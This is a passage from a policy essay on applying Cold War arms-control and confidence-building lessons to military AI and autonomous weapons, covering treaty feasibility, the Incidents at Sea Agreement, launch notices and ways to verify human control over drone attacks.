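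On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits and no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may or may not signal a change. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the summit a missed opportunity. He notes that the three countries, Britain and France have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on arms control.

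Sokov's history supports that doubt. He distinguishes dialogue, in which officials meet for a day or two and read out statements, from negotiation, in which delegations meet daily for weeks or months. He calculates that the superpowers were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years in the more than three decades after the Cold War.

### What makes a limit workable

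*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares cases from medieval crossbows to modern missiles to explain why some limits on weapons last. It argues that success depends on whether a limit is both desirable and feasible.

A limit is desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states have been far more willing to give up gas because it is less useful in battle.

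The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the limits are clear, whether states can comply with them in practice, whether they have some way to see if others are complying, and whether only a few countries need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth find that whether a limit is legally binding makes little difference, because states observe limits mainly out of fear that a rival will respond in kind.

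The table applies these criteria to two Cold War treaties and two possible limits on autonomous systems.

| | Test ban (1963) | INF Treaty (1987) | Ban on autonomous nuclear launch | Ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Low | Moderate | Low for states with secure forces | High where jamming is common |
| Horror or instability | Fallout | Very short warning of attack | Nuclear war by mistake | Machines choosing people to kill |
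| Clear line | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Hard to draw |
| Ability to comply | Easy | Easy in peacetime | Easy | Hard in wartime |
| Ability to check | Good | Good, with inspections | Very poor | Poor |
| Parties needed | Three at first | Two at first | Nine | Dozens, plus armed groups |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted, partly because the superpowers could still test underground and the rule was easy to understand. The INF Treaty also suited the conditions of 1987, when its two signatories had most of the missiles it banned. By 2007 several of Russia's neighbours had such missiles, so an effective ban needed more parties than the treaty had. The ABM Treaty also came to have too few parties, and the United States left it in 2002 because of missiles that North Korea and Iran might build.

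The framework explains the past better than it predicts the future, since historians can judge a weapon's military value only after seeing what states did with it. It also leaves out political relations. SALT II lost its chance of ratification when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations between the two countries, even though the weapons it covered, the parties and the means of checking compliance had not changed.

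### Two possible limits on autonomous systems

A ban on autonomous nuclear launch would be hard to verify because, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge, a rival probably could not observe what role AI plays in a nuclear command system. With most weapons, a ban that could not be verified would fail, because each side would fear that the other was gaining an advantage by cheating.

A state that cheated here, however, would gain very little, because a secret automatic system deters nobody and could misfire. The line between allowed and banned systems is also reasonably clear, although governments would have to define what counts as a human decision, a point long disputed in the case of the crew of the Soviet Perimeter system. The most likely holdout is a state such as North Korea that doubts it could retaliate any other way.

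Autonomous anti-personnel weapons are far harder to limit. Many people are repelled by the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill, which helps the case for limits. But militaries facing heavy jamming increasingly want these weapons, dozens of countries can make them, and it is unclear whether a weapon that attacks a vehicle with soldiers inside counts as "anti-personnel".

Nobody can see a drone's software from outside, so Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Cold War negotiators likewise banned whole classes of missile because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. The idea was sensible in October 2022, but Russia and Ukraine have since come to depend on millions of piloted drones, and neither would agree to give them up to prevent a smaller number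 of autonomous ones.

The nuclear treaties are also a poor precedent for a rule that has to work in battle, because they limited what the superpowers built and deployed in peacetime. An army would have to keep observing a ban on autonomous drones while its soldiers were dying, and Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated restrictions tend to fail in those conditions. In both world wars, countries gradually abandoned rules that allowed submarines to attack some ships but not others. A complete ban on using autonomous weapons against people would have better prospects than a list of permitted circumstances, if enough military powers wanted one. Narrower peacetime rules, for instance on how armed uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, look more achievable.

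### Did the treaties only confirm what states wanted?

Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". He thought negotiators were arguing about numbers while faster and more accurate missiles made a first strike more tempting. Cameron replies that stability was never the superpowers' only aim, and that their leaders also used treaties to keep West Germany and other countries from getting the bomb, to calm discontent at home and to preserve their joint dominance of world politics.

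Cameron draws on the historian John Maurer, who argues that SALT I helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union. It capped launchers, which the Soviets were building faster, and steered the race towards technology, where the United States was stronger. While Nixon praised the agreement for limiting a wasteful arms race, his administration kept developing a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber. Part of the purpose was to reassure allies and conservatives at home. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter."

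This account is convincing for SALT I because it explains why the American side was content to leave multiple warheads out of the treaty. On this view, a ban on autonomous nuclear launch would be easy to agree on because it would change little.

But two states can both want restraint and still fail to achieve it without an agreement. Suppose each must decide whether to build missile defences. If neither builds, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither wants to build if the other refrains, but each fears being the only one without defences.

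A government that sees a 40 percent chance that its rival will refrain does better by building, which gives it 1.4 on average, against 1.2 for refraining. If a treaty raises each government's confidence to 90 percent, refraining gives each 2.7 and building gives 1.9, so both refrain even though their preferences have not changed.

This reply works only when cheating is unattractive. If a side that built defences alone got 4 instead of 2, each government would do better by building them, no matter how much it trusted the other. A treaty would then need inspections and a credible threat of retaliation to survive. Autonomous drones in a war between equals are probably this harder case.

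The record after 1972 is mixed on whether treaties limited weapons or only confirmed existing plans. Under the INF Treaty, both sides destroyed missiles they had only recently paid for, which is hard to explain as something they already planned to do. But the end of the ABM Treaty did not immediately restart the arms race, though many of the treaty's supporters had feared it would. Edelman's CSBA paper notes that Russia and the United States still agreed in 2002 on deep cuts, to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each. The expiry of New START is now another test. If the treaty mattered, both arsenals should grow faster without it, although the Chinese build-up will make the cause hard to identify.

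Although Cameron is sceptical about motives, he credits the treaties with containing several disputes that could have led to war. He advises American leaders to preserve the treaties for as long as possible.

### Norms, and the scientists who argued against missile defence

States' views of their own interests can also change. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws two lessons about this from nuclear history: norms that states build into lasting institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Maas's third lesson is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to the "normal accidents" Charles Perrow described, so promises of "meaningful human control" will be largely inadequate.

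The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence for the lesson about norms, since four of McNamara's eight countries never built a bomb. But three of them, West Germany, Japan and Australia, also had American protection and might have refrained for that reason alone. Sweden is better evidence that the norm mattered, because it had no such guarantee and had done serious work on a bomb. The scarcity of nuclear materials also gave the norm time to take hold, but no similar scarcity slows the spread of autonomous weapons.

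The best-known expert community of the Cold War was Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both blocs, named after the Nova Scotia village where it began in 1957. At its meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defences. They reasoned that if one side built them, the other would add enough missiles to overwhelm them, leaving both sides poorer and no safer.

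Most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced, because it seemed perverse to object to a weapon that only protected people. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also rejected the argument when McNamara made it to him in June 1967, answering angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. The scientists kept meeting, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty.

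Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists considerable credit for the change. Soviet participants such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, could take the argument to people in power. Cameron's account suggests a simpler motive. Soviet leaders pressed for limits once they faced a more advanced American system, and their own defences around Moscow were not working well. The two explanations are compatible, because the American programme gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a deal, and the scientists had given them a respectable argument for accepting one that left their cities undefended. The argument probably would not have succeeded without the programme.

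AI researchers have mostly tried public appeals, such as the open letter of 2015. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, want something closer to Pugwash. They propose that AI researchers work with arms-control specialists, possibly at AI conferences, to define which military uses are dangerous and develop ways to check compliance with agreements. They also suggest that AI models could take part in international expert communities. That seems premature, because models simulated disagreement badly when Lamparth and colleagues had them play a team of advisers.

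Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and that critics consider it futile when states' interests conflict. Their proposal also depends on getting the right people to meet. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and his Soviet counterparts attended with their government's approval. A meeting of academics who have never worked on a weapon would have less influence, but the engineers who build military drones may not be free to discuss them with a rival's engineers.

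The Pugwash scientists could also appeal to generals' self-interest by arguing that a missile defence was a waste of money if the enemy could cheaply overwhelm it. AI researchers can make a similar case against automatic nuclear launch, but their case against autonomous drones has mostly consisted of moral objections and warnings about terrorists. An officer may accept those arguments and still want autonomous drones because piloted ones keep losing their signal.

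## Which Cold War measures reduced the risk of accidental war, and can they be copied?

An army that refuses to give up a weapon may still accept rules that make the weapon less likely to start a war by mistake. Between 1963 and 1988 the superpowers agreed on several confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz consider such measures useful for military AI while arms control remains premature. Some helped Cold War governments explain dangerous incidents quickly, and one reduced the number of incidents caused by ships and aircraft.

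### Explaining an event before the other side guesses

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline.

In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war, but the message could help prevent that mistake only because someone in Moscow read it and was prepared to believe it.

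Unlike the hotline, which neither side was obliged to use, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other about unexplained nuclear incidents, interference with warning systems, and any planned missile launch that would leave the launching country's territory in the other's direction (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). Each side also promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. Governments still had to judge which events were serious enough to report, and Brezhnev learned about the American false alarm of November 1979 by reading about it.

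Two later agreements made reporting routine. In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange technical notices around the clock, leaving the hotline free for leaders. A May 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, even if the missile stays over the launching country's territory.

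A launch notice gives a radar crew an innocent explanation for a missile before it appears. If the crew detects 50 launches a year and has notices for 49, it has to investigate only one. An attacker would gain little by sending a false notice, because a notice for one test missile cannot explain a hundred missiles. But the notice helps only if it reaches the crew, and Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch probably didn't.

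The United States and Russia were still exchanging launch notices in May 2026, three months after New START expired. They had also planned a joint centre for exchanging launch data, but disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust stopped it. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last better than ambitious ones. China has no launch-notice agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

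### Destroyers that would not give way

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the closest Cold War precedent for encounters between autonomous weapons because it governed how armed ships and aircraft behaved when they met. In the 1960s, Soviet warships often tried to disrupt flights from American aircraft carriers. American destroyers blocked them by steering alongside and refusing to yield, a tactic called "shouldering".

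The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) describes a collision between an American and a Soviet destroyer on 10 May 1967. The American ship, the Walker, had spent two hours keeping the Soviet destroyer away from a carrier. One observer counted 14 approaches within 100 yards before the two hulls rubbed together for about a minute. American accounts call the Soviet ship the Besslednyi, but *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) identifies it as the Veskii. The next day, a different Soviet destroyer hit the Walker and left a six-inch hole above the waterline.

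Nobody appeared to be hurt in either collision, and each side accused the other of breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested guidance that would let captains use weapons to protect their ships. The commander of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, ridiculed Ford and warned of what might happen if warships began shooting whenever they collided.

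The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968. Two months later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. Moscow did not agree to talks until November 1970, the day after a Soviet destroyer harassing the British carrier Ark Royal collided with it and two Soviet sailors died. The timing suggests that the deaths persuaded Moscow to negotiate. Naval officers then settled the terms in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from politicians.

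*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the rules of the earlier US-Soviet agreement. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships, shine lights at another ship's bridge or perform aerobatics over ships. Ships had to remain "well clear" of each other and avoid hindering a carrier that was launching or recovering aircraft. The agreement set no minimum distance, so captains had to judge what "well clear" meant. They could use a table of special signals to announce, for instance, that they were about to launch aircraft, or to confirm that they had understood a message. Each side also gave three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

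### The yearly review

The agreement had no inspectors or penalties. The navies exchanged information on incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies, and a delegation from each met once a year to review them. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes Vice Admiral John Weinel's instructions to the American team before the first review, in 1973. He told them not to look for secrets and to admit to themselves that "the Russians could be right". That meeting led to a protocol that also banned simulated attacks on merchant ships.

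The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the Harlan County, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that a Pentagon lawyer objected, arguing that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow and raised the incidents at the meeting, but left out the usual sightseeing.

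In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese efforts to recover the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the commander of its Pacific fleet recalled that the Soviets stopped. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement for the prestige it brought, because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart.

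### How much did the agreement help?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, a figure he takes from a retired American admiral. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but improving relations in the early 1970s may also have contributed. The number also depends on what counts as an incident. Bogart (2018), reviewing Winkler's book on the subject, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have reached 300 in less than eight years.

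The two navies' behavior under strain is better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and Pedrozo finds that no serious incident occurred between them. But in February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union considered its own. Rules for the high seas could not settle that dispute.

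Horowitz (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". The number of incidents could still have fallen sharply. If each incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war, cutting the number from 100 to 40 a year would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

The agreement probably lasted because it suited both navies. Neither wanted to lose a ship in a game of chicken, each could see for itself whether the other was complying, and either could resume harassment if the other cheated. American and Russian officers met in Moscow to review it again in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

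### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would keep the rules of behaviour and military consultations of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and add advance notice of where states plan to deploy autonomous systems and perhaps a hotline for handling incidents as they happen. Their best reason for copying the 1972 agreement is that rivals can observe how a drone behaves even though they cannot read its code.

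One proposal is to adopt rules that no state would gain by breaking. A state could announce, for example, that its uncrewed ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If every state did so, two patrols that met would have no reason to shoot. But software would have to determine what counts as being fired on, and a ship that mistook a flare for a missile would start a battle while following the rule.

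The 1972 agreement would need new wording to cover uncrewed aircraft and ships, because it defines aircraft as "manned" and warships as having a crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed after a collision. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that these actions would have broken the agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

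The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes a participant in a one-day workshop who guessed that the group had spent more hours thinking about such measures that day than everyone had in total before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends that the United States first declare its own rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, then try to add them to existing US-China agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, and only then negotiate fuller rules.

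### Who answers when nobody is aboard?

In the second collision of 1967, an officer on the Walker signalled to the Soviet destroyer not to cross ahead. The Soviet crew ignored the warning, but people on both ships could at least understand it. On an uncrewed ship, a remote operator or the ship's software has to reply to such a signal.

CNAS suggests agreed radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed craft, but an operator would still need time to respond. Two boats heading towards each other, each at 40 knots, close the distance at about 41 metres a second. If an operator takes two minutes to notice a signal, understand it and reply, the exchange has to begin when the boats are about five kilometres apart. Jamming could prevent any reply, which would leave software to control how the uncrewed boat responds.

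Software can recognise a fixed list of signals and respond to each in a fixed way, such as turning aside. A rule to stay "well clear" is harder to program, because the programmer has to choose a specific distance. If that distance is 500 metres, a rival who discovers it can repeatedly force an uncrewed boat to move away by coming closer than that. CNAS notes that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it reacts.

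The same CNAS study recommends a way to signal that a state has lost control of an uncrewed craft. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already do something similar, showing two red lights at night or two black balls by day. Such a signal would work for a boat that has lost its radio link and can detect the loss, but not for one that has mistaken a ferry for a warship, because its software would not detect the mistake.

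The yearly review would be the easiest part to copy. Officers could compare recordings from the machines instead of relying on crews' memories, and engineers could correct a fault in every boat at once. Governments might hesitate to share the recordings, which would also reveal how well the sensors work.

### Markings, closed areas and common tests

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. This would extend the signals of 1972, but those mostly announced actions the other crew could soon see. An observer cannot see how autonomous a drone is, and its autonomy may change during a flight, so a state could easily lie about it. Even an honest marking may make a rival more willing to attack a craft, because the rival would know it has no crew.

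Geographic limits are easier to observe. CNAS proposes keeping autonomous systems out of agreed areas, such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes, and its later study considers exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems. The Incidents at Sea Agreement included a modest version, barring formations from manoeuvring in the busiest shipping lanes. But the most dangerous places are usually disputed waters, where a government may fear that withdrawing its drones would look like giving up its claim.

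Shared testing standards have less of a Cold War precedent. The closest is the 1971 promise by each side to maintain its own safeguards against accidents. Horowitz and Scharre want militaries to publish how they test AI systems and to agree on what good testing involves. They acknowledge that better tests would also give a rival more effective weapons. A government therefore has to weigh the danger of a rival's weapons malfunctioning against the danger of their working well.

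### Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launch

Horowitz and Scharre propose that nuclear-armed states commit to human control over every launch decision. This resembles the 1971 promise on safeguards, which both sides had their own reasons to keep even though neither could inspect the other's compliance. They also propose a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons, arguing that states find it easier to give up weapons they have not yet deployed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, but Horowitz has since called it more a torpedo than a platform, so a ban limited to craft that return to base might not cover it.

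In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) proposes going further than the launch pledges by requiring human control over software that informs major battlefield decisions. This rule would also cover the advice that leaders receive, which the pledges leave out. He suggests working up to binding rules through meetings of experts, official talks and voluntary restraint.

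Governments have so far made promises without any means of checking them. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It commits states to test military AI, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to build in safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia have not. The revised version dropped a clause calling for human control over nuclear weapons.

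In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. China's account included the same point. The statement did not define human control or create any way to discuss a suspected breach. About a year later the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution that urged nuclear-armed states to affirm publicly that AI would not make launch decisions on its own. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had already made much the same promise.

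Progress between the United States and China has depended heavily on meetings between their leaders. Biden and Xi reopened military talks and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when they met in November 2023, Lawfare reported. In September 2026, after another summit, the United States announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

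President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The agreement Bessent described covers far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, but officials cannot hold each other to it without a written text.

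### When one side wants the risk

All these measures depend on both sides wanting to avoid an incident. But China objects to American surveillance near its coast, and a safety rule would reduce the danger of a collision, which is one of the few things that might persuade the United States to conduct it less often.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after their emergency landing. The two countries had set up a hotline and a forum for military consultations in 1998, but American officials still spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to discuss the crash. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CNAS thinks China treats military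 contacts as a reward for good behaviour, whereas American officials consider them most useful when relations are worst.

Pedrozo also objects to a US-China version of the 1972 agreement because a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover cargo ships. In March 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that an American surveillance ship was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. Drones offer similar ways around the rules, because a private contractor can operate them and outsiders may be unable to tell which state is responsible. Pedrozo's argument that China lacked a navy worthy of such an agreement is weaker now, since China had no aircraft carriers when he wrote and now has three.

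Even when measures fail to prevent a clash, they can limit the harm. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but CNAS thinks guns might well have killed more. At sea, China, the United States and other Pacific countries adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters in 2014. Marine Link reported that American military officials believed this and other agreements had helped prevent a repeat of the worst recent encounters. Chinese warships have still made dangerously close approaches since then.

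Uncrewed craft may make harassment more tempting, and losing a drone may do less to push governments to negotiate than the deaths in the Ark Royal collision apparently did. In a severe crisis, states might want to keep the option of attacking each other's drones because it is milder than attacking crews. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises found confidence-building measures might not work in those conditions. The CNAS proposal would let either side suspend most of its rules at any time, which makes the rules easier to accept but also lets states abandon them when they are most needed.

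No agreement can force a government to answer a call, but routine use of a line can make a failure to answer harder to excuse. The staff of the risk reduction centres exchange notices on ordinary days, so each side knows that the link works and someone is on duty. If the United States and China used their new incident channel for small mishaps, they would find out before a crisis whether anyone answers.

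## Could limits on autonomous weapons be verified?

A hotline can work even if neither side knows exactly what weapons the other has, but governments that agree to limit weapons will each want evidence that the other is complying. During the Cold War, they nearly always verified compliance by finding something physical, such as a silo or a warhead that gave off neutrons. An autonomous drone may have no distinguishing physical feature, because software can be the only difference between it and a piloted drone.

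### How the superpowers checked each other

SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that talks on a similar freeze failed in 1964, and they credit better satellites with the later success. Diplomats used the term "national technical means" for satellites and other ways of gathering intelligence on a rival without its help.

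Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. START, whose text is published by Equipo Nizkor, used a counting rule instead. Each missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database. Each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number that type had carried in any flight test, and the rival could watch the tests. Fifty missiles of a new type tested with up to ten warheads would therefore count as 500 warheads.

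Later treaties required more paperwork, which made cheating easier to spot. Under New START, every missile and bomber had its own identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Any missile an inspector found that was not on the list was a violation, whatever its purpose. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, compared with 28 short-notice inspections under START, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each New START inspection covered more. These checks depended on cooperation, and the State Department (2025) reported that Russia had refused inspections since 2022, the year before it suspended its participation.

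The INF Treaty was harder to verify. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which had one. Both travelled on trucks in sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at some former SS-20 bases. The SS-25 was slightly larger, as The Moscow Times (2012) notes, although Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical. The Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

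The solution was to measure the neutrons that warheads give off, which pass through a canister's walls. A START document from the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission describes detectors filled with helium-3 and surrounded by polyethylene, a plastic that slows fast neutrons so that the gas can absorb them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. At later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. If not, the Soviets had to open it. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever its reading.

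The test could be crude and still work. If three warheads gave off three times as many neutrons as one, the reading would be 200 percent above the single-warhead benchmark. The test also revealed very little about how the warhead was built. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

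One factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, had made both missiles. American inspectors stayed at its gates and X-rayed missile rail cars as they left, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah that had made motors for the Pershing II. The arrangement lasted until May 2001, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that handled inspections. None of these checks required knowing how a computer would behave.

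### Two identical drones

Suppose a government has promised to use only piloted attack drones, and an inspector visiting one of its bases finds two drones on a bench. They have the same frame, camera, radio, processor and explosive charge, and both can recognise a truck and steer into it. The first waits for an operator to choose the truck. The second chooses one itself if it receives no signal from its operator for ten seconds.

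The inspector can weigh, photograph and X-ray the drones, and the results will match. If the army lets the inspector read the software, the inspector may find the ten-second rule. But the army could delete the rule before the visit and reload it on every drone at the base that evening. To cheat on the INF Treaty in the same way, the Soviet Union would have had to hide missiles weighing more than 30 tonnes each and then bring them back.

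Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, judged it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. A US government commission on AI called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it wanted research into ways around the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the same difficulty in data centres. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace distinguishing it from a permitted one.

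### Limiting what an inspector can see

One way to avoid the software problem is to limit the machine instead. Gubrud and Altmann thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because most of them have no room for a person. By 2024 Altmann had concluded that it was too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft and would not give them up soon. Scharre and Lamberth's suggested ban on small armed drones faces the same obstacle.

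Limits on range are less drastic but harder to check than they look. A former American negotiator of the INF Treaty, writing in Just Security, explains that engineers must test a ballistic missile at close to its full range before they can trust it. They can trust a cruise missile after testing it at half its range, and the same is probably true of some autonomous weapons. If a treaty banned drones that could fly more than 1,000 kilometres, a rival that saw one fly 600 could not tell whether it was legal. The negotiator suggests either banning a class of weapon regardless of range or exchanging detailed design data, but states may refuse to do either.

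A limit on size, range or payload could still reduce the damage autonomous weapons do. But it would not keep a person in control of them, and it would restrict piloted drones just as much.

### Inspecting the code or the chip

One way to stop an army from changing its software after an inspection, which Lamberth and Scharre consider in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, is to put a monitoring device on each weapon that alerts inspectors to any change. But a routine update just before a conflict could look like preparation to break the treaty. Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia keep changing their software to cope with jamming, so such alerts would be frequent and mostly meaningless.

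The alternative is to build the rule into hardware, for instance in memory that nobody can rewrite. An army would then have to replace a component to cheat, which is slower than a software update but not very hard on a small drone. Inspectors would also need to check that the component controlled the weapon.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices that check what AI chips are doing. It deals mainly with data centres but suggests that militaries might adapt the devices for drones. A state could stop the checks at any moment, so the proposal relies on each side wanting them to continue and being able to do the same if the other stops. Those conditions might hold in peacetime, but on the first day of a war, a state that switched off the checks would have its autonomous drones before anyone could respond.

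Cryptography can prove which program ran without revealing the program, but the process is slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a proof took 803 seconds for a single run of a mid-sized language model on a data-centre chip. A drone's vision software would be much smaller, so the proof should take less time, and it could be produced after the attack. But the proof would show only that the approved program had run, and a second program might have given the order to fire.

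Controlling the supply of chips looks even less promising for drones. Training a large AI model takes enormous computing power, but using a trained one takes far less. Lamberth and Scharre also report that the computing power needed to train software to a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly 4,000-fold fall. Restrictions on chips may slow work on the most advanced models, but they are unlikely to stop an army from training a drone to recognise a truck.

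### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed to check the attack instead of the weapon. Armies could keep remotely operated weapons but would have to be able to show, afterwards, that a person had ordered each use of force. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sets out an updated version:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given, a video of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
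2. A "glass box", whose design is public, uses a mathematical formula to turn the recording into a short code called a hash, and stores it with the time. Changing one bit of the recording would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
3. The station sends the code and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fired.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the recordings.
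5. Months later, the organisation picks an attack, asks for the recording and runs it through the same formula. If the codes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack.

If the console logged an order at 14:03:07, a weapon firing at 14:03:09 would be consistent with human control, but one firing at 14:03:05 would have fired before the order. The organisation could examine a random sample of attacks rather than every one. If one attack in a hundred lacked a human order, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

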